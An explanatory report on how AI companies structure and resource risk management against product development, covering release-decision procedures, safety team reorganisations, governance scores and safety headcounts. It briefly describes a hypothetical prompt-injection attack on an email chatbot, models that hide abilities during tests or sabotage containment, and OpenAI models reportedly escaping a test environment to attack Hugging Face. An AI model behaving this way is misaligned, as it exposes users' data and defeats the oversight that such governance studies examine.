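# How AI companies structure and resource risk management relative to product development

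## What does risk management mean inside an AI company?

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong with an activity, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and doing something about it. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have done this for decades. AI companies started later, and they do it alongside product development, which means building, training, launching and selling AI models and services, including the research that makes models more capable. Both activities draw on the same budgets and often the same people, so every company must decide, openly or by default, how much goes to each.

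*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) applies the risk management practices of older industries to AI and divides them into four parts. A company identifies its risks, including ones nobody has noticed yet. It analyses them against its risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept. It treats them by taking measures to reduce them. It governs the process by settling who decides, who advises and who checks.

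Some risks fall on the company, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Others fall on people outside it, as when a model helps someone plan a biological attack or a hiring tool discriminates. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI observed that risk management teams at big technology companies dealt mostly with risks to the business, and that harm to society was usually not a major concern. A company can therefore have a large risk department that does little about the harms its models might cause.

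The risk function is the group of people whose main job is to find, assess, reduce or check risks, rather than build or sell products. In many industries it has a central department under a chief risk officer. Campos and colleagues insist that this officer is responsible for the quality of the process but owns no risks, and so challenges decisions without making them. AI companies usually spread the work of the risk function across several teams with different names.

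### The kinds of work, and why counts differ

| Kind of work | What people do | Does it also improve the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Study how to make models behave as intended, and how to notice when they do not | Often. Customers prefer a model that follows instructions |
| Testing before release | Look for dangerous abilities, and attack the model to find its weaknesses (red teaming) | Somewhat. It finds faults, but it can also hold up a launch |
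| Safeguards | Build filters, monitoring and other measures that reduce misuse or harmful behaviour of a model in use | Partly. Harmful answers become rarer, but the model may refuse harmless requests |
| Security | Protect systems, customers' data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Yes for customers' data, less for the weights |
| Responsible AI | Work on fairness, privacy, reliability and other harms from AI products | Often, above all where reliability is concerned |
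| Legal compliance | Interpret the law and prepare what the company must disclose | Rarely, though it can open a market |
| Internal audit | Check for the board whether the rest of the system works | Hardly at all |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) separates security from safeguards, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Responsible AI has no universally accepted definition, according to *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), which adapts seven headings from a European Commission expert group: reliability, privacy and data governance, human interaction, transparency, societal and environmental wellbeing, fairness, and accountability. Two companies with equally large responsible AI programmes may therefore be doing quite different things. Legal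 compliance includes drafting risk factors, the entries in a prospectus or annual report that list material risks (those a reasonable investor would probably consider important).

The table's last column explains much of the disagreement over how big a company's safety effort is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how much safety tests overlapped with general ability in the chat models of the time. They condensed each model's scores on twelve tests of general ability into one capability score, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on tests that researchers had offered as measures of safety. The correlation was 79% and 62% for two popular alignment tests, which reward the answers people prefer. The capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this yardstick the alignment tests measured little beyond general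 ability.

Those models are long out of date, and the result concerns benchmarks rather than teams, but the accounting problem remains. Work that makes a model both more helpful and less harmful can be classed as either product or safety work, and a company that wants to look careful has a reason to call it safety. Excluding all such work would also be wrong, because work that improves a product may still reduce risk. A hypothetical company might have 20 people testing for dangerous abilities, 60 building safeguards, 80 in security and 140 training models to follow instructions as intended. Its risk function could be counted as 20 people or 300, depending on which of these groups are included.

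### Frontier developers and adopters

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company is no longer a frontier developer if its models fall behind.

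An adopter uses AI, or builds on another company's models, without training frontier models itself. Reuel and colleagues surveyed 1,000 organisations and asked executives whether their company developed models, modified other companies' models or used them unchanged. Companies in the last two groups are adopters. So is a bank that trains its own fraud detector, because a fraud detector is not a frontier model.

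A frontier developer has to find out whether its new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. An adopter mostly relies on its supplier for that, and its own risk work covers which model to buy, what data to give it and who checks the output. An adopter's report that it has a mature responsible AI programme is therefore very little evidence of how a frontier developer handles the dangers of the underlying model.

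### What a risk function needs

A risk function needs people, compute, money, time before launch, and authority. Product teams want all five as well.

People who can do risk management are scarce because product development needs the same skills. An engineer who can uncover a model's hidden abilities can usually also improve its performance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the scarcity of AI safety specialists as one reason that audits of the models themselves are expensive.

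Compute is the processing power that companies use to train, test and run models. A thorough test may run a model many thousands of times, and some safety research involves training models purely to study them. Companies could use the same chips to train the next product or serve paying customers. Money is more flexible, since it can buy outside testers, security equipment or higher salaries. But a product team can support its request with a revenue forecast, whereas a good risk team mostly prevents accidents, and the value of that is hard to estimate.

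Timing is also a problem, because nobody can test a finished model until it exists, and by then the company may have promised a launch date. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major model releases came roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a month of testing takes up more than a quarter of the time between releases. Campos and colleagues propose doing most of the risk work during planning, before the final training run. They argue that strong protections take a long time to build, and that people who start well before deployment face less pressure to give way to a deadline. Developers can plan ahead to some extent by using scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size or computing power and its performance, to forecast which danger levels a model is likely to reach. Because these forecasts can be wrong, Campos and colleagues also want measurements throughout training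 and after release.

Authority covers the right to see what is going on, to object, and to delay or stop a release. A team with staff and chips but no authority can only give advice, which managers can ignore. Even when a team has considerable authority, senior leadership may hold an override, the power to go ahead against the team's advice. Authority can also extend to the other four resources. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "overseeing implementation of this policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources".

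### The three lines model

Large companies in many industries divide these duties using the three lines model. Business teams are responsible for the risks of what they make and sell. A separate risk function supports and challenges them. Internal audit checks both and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, maintains the best-known version. It reissued the model in its *Statements of Position* on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure did not change.

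An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A company wants its chatbot to read a user's email and answer routine messages.

1. **The product team (first line).** The product manager writes down what could go wrong. A stranger might send a message containing hidden instructions that trick the chatbot into forwarding private mail. This risk belongs to the product team, so its engineers add a step in which the user must approve each reply. The manager enters the risk, the fix and the name of the person responsible in the risk register, the company's running list of risks.

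2. **The risk function (second line).** A risk specialist reads the entry and doubts that users will look at what they approve. Testers from the risk function attack the feature 200 times and get private mail out of it nine times. The specialist recommends that the chatbot should never forward attachments, and that the launch should wait two weeks for further tests. The head of product accepts the restriction and refuses the delay. The chief risk officer takes the dispute to the chief executive, who decides to launch on schedule. That is an override, and the risk function records the reasons.

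3. **Internal audit (third line).** Four months later, auditors examine how the company handled the feature. They do not decide afresh whether it should have launched. They check whether the testers had the access they needed, whether the restriction really went live and whether the board heard about the override. They discover that nobody repeated the attacks after the company updated the underlying model, and they tell the board's audit committee, which asks the chief executive for a remedy.

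The IIA describes the lines as roles that operate at the same time, though their numbering misleads people into thinking of a sequence. A sensible risk specialist would talk to the product manager while a feature is still being sketched, and one person may hold both product and risk duties. Auditors, by contrast, make no management decisions and do not give assurance on work they were recently responsible for. The risk function has no such separation, and the IIA says its roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines.

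Schuett points out that many people use "internal audit" for any audit a company carries out on itself. In corporate governance, the term means a specific function that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. A safety team that reviews its own company's model is doing an internal audit only in the broader sense.

Auditors also have to choose what to examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and of governance, such as who may approve or override a release. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Governance audits are cheap, and their findings last longer. The cheapest audits therefore give the least direct evidence of how the model behaves, although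 Gomez and colleagues think governance and systems matter more as safety comes to depend on a company's controls.

Schuett's 2022 article set out who would fill each role in an AI company. Product managers or research leads would own the risks, and an executive such as the chief technology officer would have final responsibility. Risk management, legal and compliance staff would challenge them. Schuett advised companies not to give risk management to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, even though they seem suited to it, and wrote that these teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for it. Judging by public information, neither the big technology companies nor the AI research labs had adopted the model at the time, though the big companies had internal auditors. The roles can still be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves training and deployment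 decisions and oversees the safety policy, and Stelling and colleagues could not determine whether the post belonged to the first line or the second.

The three lines model faces serious objections, most of them from banking. Staff who earn profits have often had stronger incentives to take risks than to reduce them. Risk staff may be too close to those colleagues, know too little to challenge them, or see only what those colleagues choose to show them. When several groups share responsibility, each can assume that another is handling the problem. Schuett accepts these weaknesses but thinks that a clear allocation of duties would still expose risks that no team is covering. The evidence cannot settle the dispute, because Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, only research on internal audit by itself. In one such study, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational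 companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Perception is a weak measure of risk, and findings from German multinationals may not apply to AI companies. The model is useful for mapping duties, but nobody has shown that companies that follow it do less harm.

### From ethics teams to safety frameworks

AI companies built their risk functions piece by piece. In the late 2010s, large technology companies set up ethics boards and responsible AI teams, such as Microsoft's Aether Committee, and much of the discussion concerned bias, privacy and transparency. As models became more general, developers began to look for capabilities that could cause much greater harm. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks, policies that set out which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company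 will do when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and at the AI Seoul Summit that year 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve published frameworks with risk management in older industries. None of the twelve established a central risk function to coordinate the work, though a company's actual practice may differ from what it puts in writing.

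## Where does the risk function sit, and who can stop a release?

A risk team's place on the organisation chart largely determines who funds it and which models it can examine. Its power over a release depends on the company's rules for launch decisions. Frontier developers publish these rules in their safety frameworks. The rules may require one officer's approval for every launch while giving a department of several hundred people no vote.

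### Five ways to place the risk function

Large companies use five main arrangements, often more than one at a time.

| Arrangement | Example | Who sets the budget | What risk staff can see | Can they say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety organisation | OpenAI before July 2026 | Top management | Whatever researchers and product teams share | They can object to top management |
| Safety inside the research division | OpenAI since July 2026 | Research leaders, within limits from the top | Models still in training | They can object to a research executive |
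| Central office with staff in product teams | Microsoft | Headquarters for the office, product divisions for most of the others | Cases that product teams send up | The office can set conditions in sensitive cases |
| Review by product teams or by software | Meta's 2025 plan | Mostly the product teams | Answers to a questionnaire | Only when a case reaches a human reviewer |
| Named officer | Anthropic | Top management, with the officer overseeing whether resources suffice | Full risk reports and major contracts | On paper, yes |

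Companies rarely disclose who approves a safety budget, so most of that column is an inference from reporting lines.

A separate safety organisation has its own head, roughly level with the heads of research and product. When they disagree, the dispute goes to someone above all of them, usually the chief executive. The drawback is that safety staff depend on researchers to tell them what is in training and to give them a working copy of the model. If the copy arrives a week before launch, there is little time to fix anything. Safety staff inside the research division see the model much earlier and can influence how their colleagues train it, but their disputes go to an executive who also has to deliver the next model.

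Microsoft has too many products containing AI for one office to examine them all. According to the company's responsible AI transparency reports, a central Office of Responsible AI writes the rules, and product teams assess their own systems with help from colleagues who act as responsible AI "champions". The teams refer sensitive cases to the central office, such as a system that could injure someone or affect a person's legal position. This spreads expertise at modest cost. The weakness is that the office cannot object to a case it never receives, and a champion who works for a product division may hesitate to refer one.

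Meta's plan relied even more on product teams. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it went live. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and immediately receive a decision listing the risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for new or complex ones. Such a system gives much of the authority to whoever writes the questionnaire and decides which answers trigger a human review. The plan concerned features of apps such as Instagram, and Meta has a separate safety framework for dangerous capabilities in its models.

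Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the officer keeps the power to approve models and the duty to oversee resources, and also checks major contracts against the policy. Anthropic does not specify whether the officer can take staff or chips away from a product team. It deals with competition for resources partly by publishing a roadmap of safety goals and grading its own progress, because it says this work needs sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with commercial priorities.

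### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has repeatedly changed its arrangement. In May 2024 it closed the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at that point. In February 2026 OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team, a small group that explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Neither team's main job was to review releases, so the closures are better evidence of OpenAI's research priorities than of its checks on launches.

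The July 2026 change did affect the people who test models. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, newly titled VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024 and whose work had included the tests for dangerous capabilities, was leaving. Saachi Jain took over for the time being. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

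In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added the company's denial a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two sides disagree about whether a team still exists, but neither disputes that senior people in separate subject areas now lead the work.

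Those subjects match the categories that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks most closely. The framework also lists dangers that cut across subjects, such as a model that hides its abilities during tests or sabotages the measures meant to contain it. The spokesperson didn't name a leader for these. Somebody may well be responsible for them, but Constantin's main worry, that no single team now sees all the risks together, is most plausible here.

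### Should safety staff work under research?

Supporters of a merger can point out that some dangers now appear long before a release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review at launch would have come too late. Engineers have to build protection against such accidents into training runs and research computers, which requires the researchers' cooperation.

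OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published five weeks after news of the merger, describes several changes of this kind. The company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) that involve tools and its stronger models. It also began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. A safety team inside research can make such changes without negotiating with another division for access. But the attack on Hugging Face would have pushed any company toward similar changes, so these are weak evidence that the merger itself helped.

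The objection is that safety staff now report to an executive who is also responsible for research, and who must weigh any safety delay against their own schedule. A disagreement that would once have reached the chief executive can end one level lower, and the board may never hear of it. Banks separate their risk departments from their traders to avoid this conflict of interest.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different jobs. People who design safer training methods gain a lot from sitting with researchers. People who judge whether a finished model is safe enough also need early access, but they need a manager who loses nothing when they give an unwelcome answer. A company can therefore merge the first job into research with little harm, as long as someone outside research does the second. This makes the independence of OpenAI's release review more important than it was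 before July.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

The procedure below comes from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law and refers readers to version 2 for details of how it makes deployment decisions. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

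1. OpenAI first settles whether the procedure applies. It covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as much more capable agents for internal use and major changes to existing models. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

2. Staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

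3. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study, perhaps by outside experts. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with Critical capability opens up a new kind of threat.

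4. If the model has High capability, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, request more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

5. The chief executive, or a person whom the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to launch.

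6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

The Safety Advisory Group cannot stop anything by itself. Under the framework, leadership may decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". Because the group doesn't make the decision, the chief executive hardly needs a power to override it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and provides the resources for the safeguards the group recommends.

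The group's membership is another weak point. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from the day version 2 came out, the framework did not name the members, although a spokesperson said who was leading the group. Without knowing the members, outsiders cannot tell how many also have launch targets to meet.

The board's power is stronger on paper, but OpenAI does not need the board's agreement to launch a model. The chief executive's decision stands unless directors intervene. They can order the company to withdraw a model after launch, which helps if the danger builds up slowly but does little if someone has already misused the model.

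*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the original version, objected to the absence of vetoes. It called for all four groups in the process to agree before a risky deployment, so that a launch would be harder to approve than to halt. Version 2 still leaves the decision with leadership. Making approval harder than refusal seems better, at least for models above the High threshold, because the harms in question could kill thousands of people. Four vetoes would have drawbacks, though. The most nervous group could block a useful model on thin evidence, and each group might relax because it expected another to catch a problem.

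OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit what it is doing, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but the conditions do not include board approval.

### What happens above the Critical threshold

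One rule in the framework resembles an automatic stop. When a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI soon had to apply this part of the framework to Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical capability. On 1 September it concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in the Critical category, and the company planned to release it with stronger safeguards.

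Version 2 of the framework did not define a Critical standard of safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in mid-August it was still planning the update. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards, and under the framework's ordinary rules, the same leadership that decides on launches decides when that has happened. The rule forces OpenAI to do this work before it carries on, but it gives no one outside the leadership a say in whether the work is good enough.

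OpenAI has since added a faster way to stop training and internal use. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this by calling it an immediate halt, because people still have to act. Unlike the release procedure, this rule makes a pause the default when there is doubt, and the staff on call do not have to wait for the chief executive.

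In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI intended to do this but was still writing the rules.

All these procedures depend on staff being willing to report bad news. Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a violation and ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Later in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the board committee and the advisory group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals made former colleagues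 afraid to disagree openly or work with outside experts, and that staff no longer knew what was allowed. They also deny being the source of a press leak. The letter gives one side of a dispute in which the writers have an interest, but two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they were well placed to know how freely safety staff could speak.

### How Anthropic decides

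Anthropic builds its procedure around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and some that only staff use. It describes the dangers, the measures against them, and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for developing or deploying models can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing directors.

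Many launches happen between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. The policy does not require the same sequence of approvals for that analysis as for the reports, and relies instead on the officer's general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions.

Both the chief executive and the officer have to approve a Risk Report, so either of them can apparently block it. That gives Anthropic's officer more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. It is hard to say how much this power would matter in a real conflict, because the policy's governance rules do not cover what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the officer, or whether the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to sign. If the chief executive can remove the officer at will,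 the officer could perhaps use the veto only once.

Anthropic may want to go ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, so its own model adds relatively little risk. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. When this analysis plays a major role in the decision, two signatures are not enough, and the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This guards against using other companies' risks as an excuse, and it is a stricter safeguard than OpenAI's public acknowledgement. Its strength depends heavily on who decides whether the analysis played a major role, which the policy does not specify.

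Anthropic has loosened its rules in another respect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 of the RSP (24 February 2026) separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence.

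The argument is serious, but every frontier developer can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That condition will rarely hold in a close race. When it doesn't, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the choice to its leaders.

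Anthropic partly compensates by letting more people see its risk assessments. At least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions, whereas OpenAI staff can request a summary. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. These reviewers cannot delay a launch, though their comments can embarrass the company. Anthropic asks them to publish those comments within 30 days of receiving the report, which may be after the release decision.

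Anthropic staff also have less reason than before to fear the Responsible Scaling Officer when they report violations. An earlier version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for anonymous reports to the officer. The current version lets staff choose who receives a report, and the options include an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

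### What Google DeepMind and xAI leave open

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a dangerous capability level could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety argument adequate. The company named several internal councils that might be involved, but did not explain which of them decides in a given case, or whether the head of Google DeepMind or Google's management can overrule them. Whether they can be overruled matters because Google puts the same models into its search engine and office software, where other executives have launch dates to keep.

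xAI's published framework refers to risk owners, who form the first line in the three lines model. xAI has not identified an officer or committee outside the development teams whose approval a launch needs. It may have an effective informal arrangement, for instance one in which a senior engineer can simply call a halt. Outsiders have no way of checking that, and an informal arrangement can disappear when the engineer leaves.

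### How the frameworks score on governance

A December 2025 comparison by Stelling and colleagues shows how common these gaps are. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving a quotation and a reason for each score. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

All twelve companies scored poorly overall, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The study also calculates the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best performer on each criterion.

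| Area | Median company | Best practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is largest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks do not exist yet. If that is right, most companies could improve quickly by copying each other, because naming an officer and writing down what happens when that officer objects doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

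The twelve companies had a median score of zero on whether they have an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 (a company from the United Arab Emirates) scored 25% each for mentioning a related post without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. In many frameworks it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and phrases such as "may consider" often softened the commitment to pause.

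These scores measure documents, so a company with strict habits and a vague framework will score badly. The researchers recorded whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They all worked at SaferAI, and their criteria build on a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the study. Different criteria might give less weight to the practices of banks and power stations, but any reasonable set would be unlikely to show that most companies had made clear who can stop a release.

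Anthropic has since replaced the policy on which it was scored. The Responsible Scaling Officer role remains, with much the same duties, so its 75% score would probably not change. The new policy adds outside reviews of some Risk Reports, which might raise Anthropic's marks for audit, although outside reviewers are not an internal audit function. Its weaker commitment to pause could lower the marks for treating risks. OpenAI has changed its staff structure more than its written procedure, and a new score for that procedure would not reflect the July 2026 merger.

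## How much do companies put into risk work compared with product work?

Writing clear release rules takes few resources, but testing models, monitoring them and learning how to control them requires staff and chips. Frontier developers publish only partial information about how much of each they assign to this work. In the few overall figures available, safety accounts for well under a tenth of staff or research compute. These figures are rough, use different definitions of safety, and may exclude risk work such as security and legal compliance.

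### Counting people

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated how many people at the leading AI companies work on safety in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's unsigned summary of the column, puts the number at roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Olson called the estimate rough, and according to Mentat, the column does not explain the counting method or define a safety role.

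The companies behind this average differ widely. Mentat mentions reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. That seems low for two companies that each run several safety research teams, so Olson probably counted researchers and few others. The total of 11,000 also includes many Google DeepMind scientists whose work has little to do with language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of the work on those models than it is.

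The companies could answer this question by publishing their own numbers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked for them in the survey behind its 2026 AI Safety Index. It asked companies to name every team that works mainly on technical safety research, state its mission, and estimate its number of full-time technical staff. Companies had to count each person once, under their main team, and distinguish immediate product safety, such as stopping jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), from research meant for future models.

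Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount in the survey, reporting "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center, all working on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including Preparedness and dangerous capability evaluations, but these could involve 40 people or 400. Anthropic named four teams "and more", Meta named two, and Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank. OpenAI seems to have chosen not to give a headcount, since it answered other questions at length, such as what outside testers may publish.

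Companies have defensible reasons to withhold figures on how much they put into risk work. Competitors poach safety researchers, and a company that counts risk work strictly will look worse than one that counts it generously. Companies could reduce the second problem by publishing figures for each team and letting readers decide which teams to include.

### How the definition changes the answer

The table shows how much the number of safety staff at an invented company with 5,000 employees can vary with the definition. It starts with the narrowest definition and adds one group at a time.

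| Group added to the count | People in the group | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who study how to control and understand models | 90 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Testers who look for dangerous capabilities | 40 | 130 | 2.6% |
| Engineers who build safeguards | 130 | 260 | 5.2% |
| Security staff | 250 | 510 | 10.2% |
| Policy enforcement staff, who investigate and ban abusive users | 290 | 800 | 16.0% |

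The share rises almost ninefold although nobody has joined the company or changed jobs. The share can also change while the definition of safety stays the same. If 2,500 of the 5,000 employees are technical staff, the first three groups make up 10.4% of technical staff, twice their share of the whole company. If the company hires a contractor to handle abusive users, most of the last group leaves the payroll, but the work continues.

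The right total depends on the reader's concern. For someone worried about future models that nobody can control, it is the first group, perhaps together with the second. Safeguards and policy enforcement are most relevant to someone worried about fraud committed with today's chatbot. Including all the security staff is harder to justify, since any software company of that size would employ many of them.

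The groups also grow for different reasons. Policy enforcement has to expand with the number of users, while research into controlling models has to keep up with how capable the models are. A company whose user base triples can therefore report a larger share of its resources going to safety in a year when it adds no researchers.

### Where the new jobs are

Public job postings can indicate which parts of a company are about to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, categorizes the openings that leading developers listed in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. They were the largest category at both companies. All research roles combined made up 12% of openings at Anthropic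 and 7% at OpenAI.

Much of the growth was in technical jobs that help customers use AI. Their share of openings rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. The engineers in these jobs might well have the skills to build safeguards.

OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listed jobs, which implies about 700 openings in total, including roughly 200 in sales and 50 in research. OpenAI was trying to fill about as many sales jobs as it reportedly had safety staff.

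Denain and Hutcheson warn that openings are a poor guide to existing staff, since one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. They also do not report safety roles separately, and some of these probably fall under engineering or policy. The data support only the conclusion that sales was growing faster than the rest of the company. Safety would need to grow as fast as the company overall to keep its share. Mentat notes that, three days after Olson's column, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce during 2026. With about 200 safety staff, it would have to hire nearly 200 more to keep the same proportion.

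### OpenAI's two figures of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The amount was fixed and the company was growing very fast, so the pledge was smaller than the fifth of OpenAI's chips that many people took it to mean.

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in mid-2023 and gave the team 20 of them at once, and that capacity then grew as fast as spending. OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share of total compute fell from 20% to about 7% after one year, 2% after two years and less than 1% after three.

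The team seems not to have received even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. The original announcement included no yearly schedule for outsiders to check, so they had to rely on the press and departing employees.

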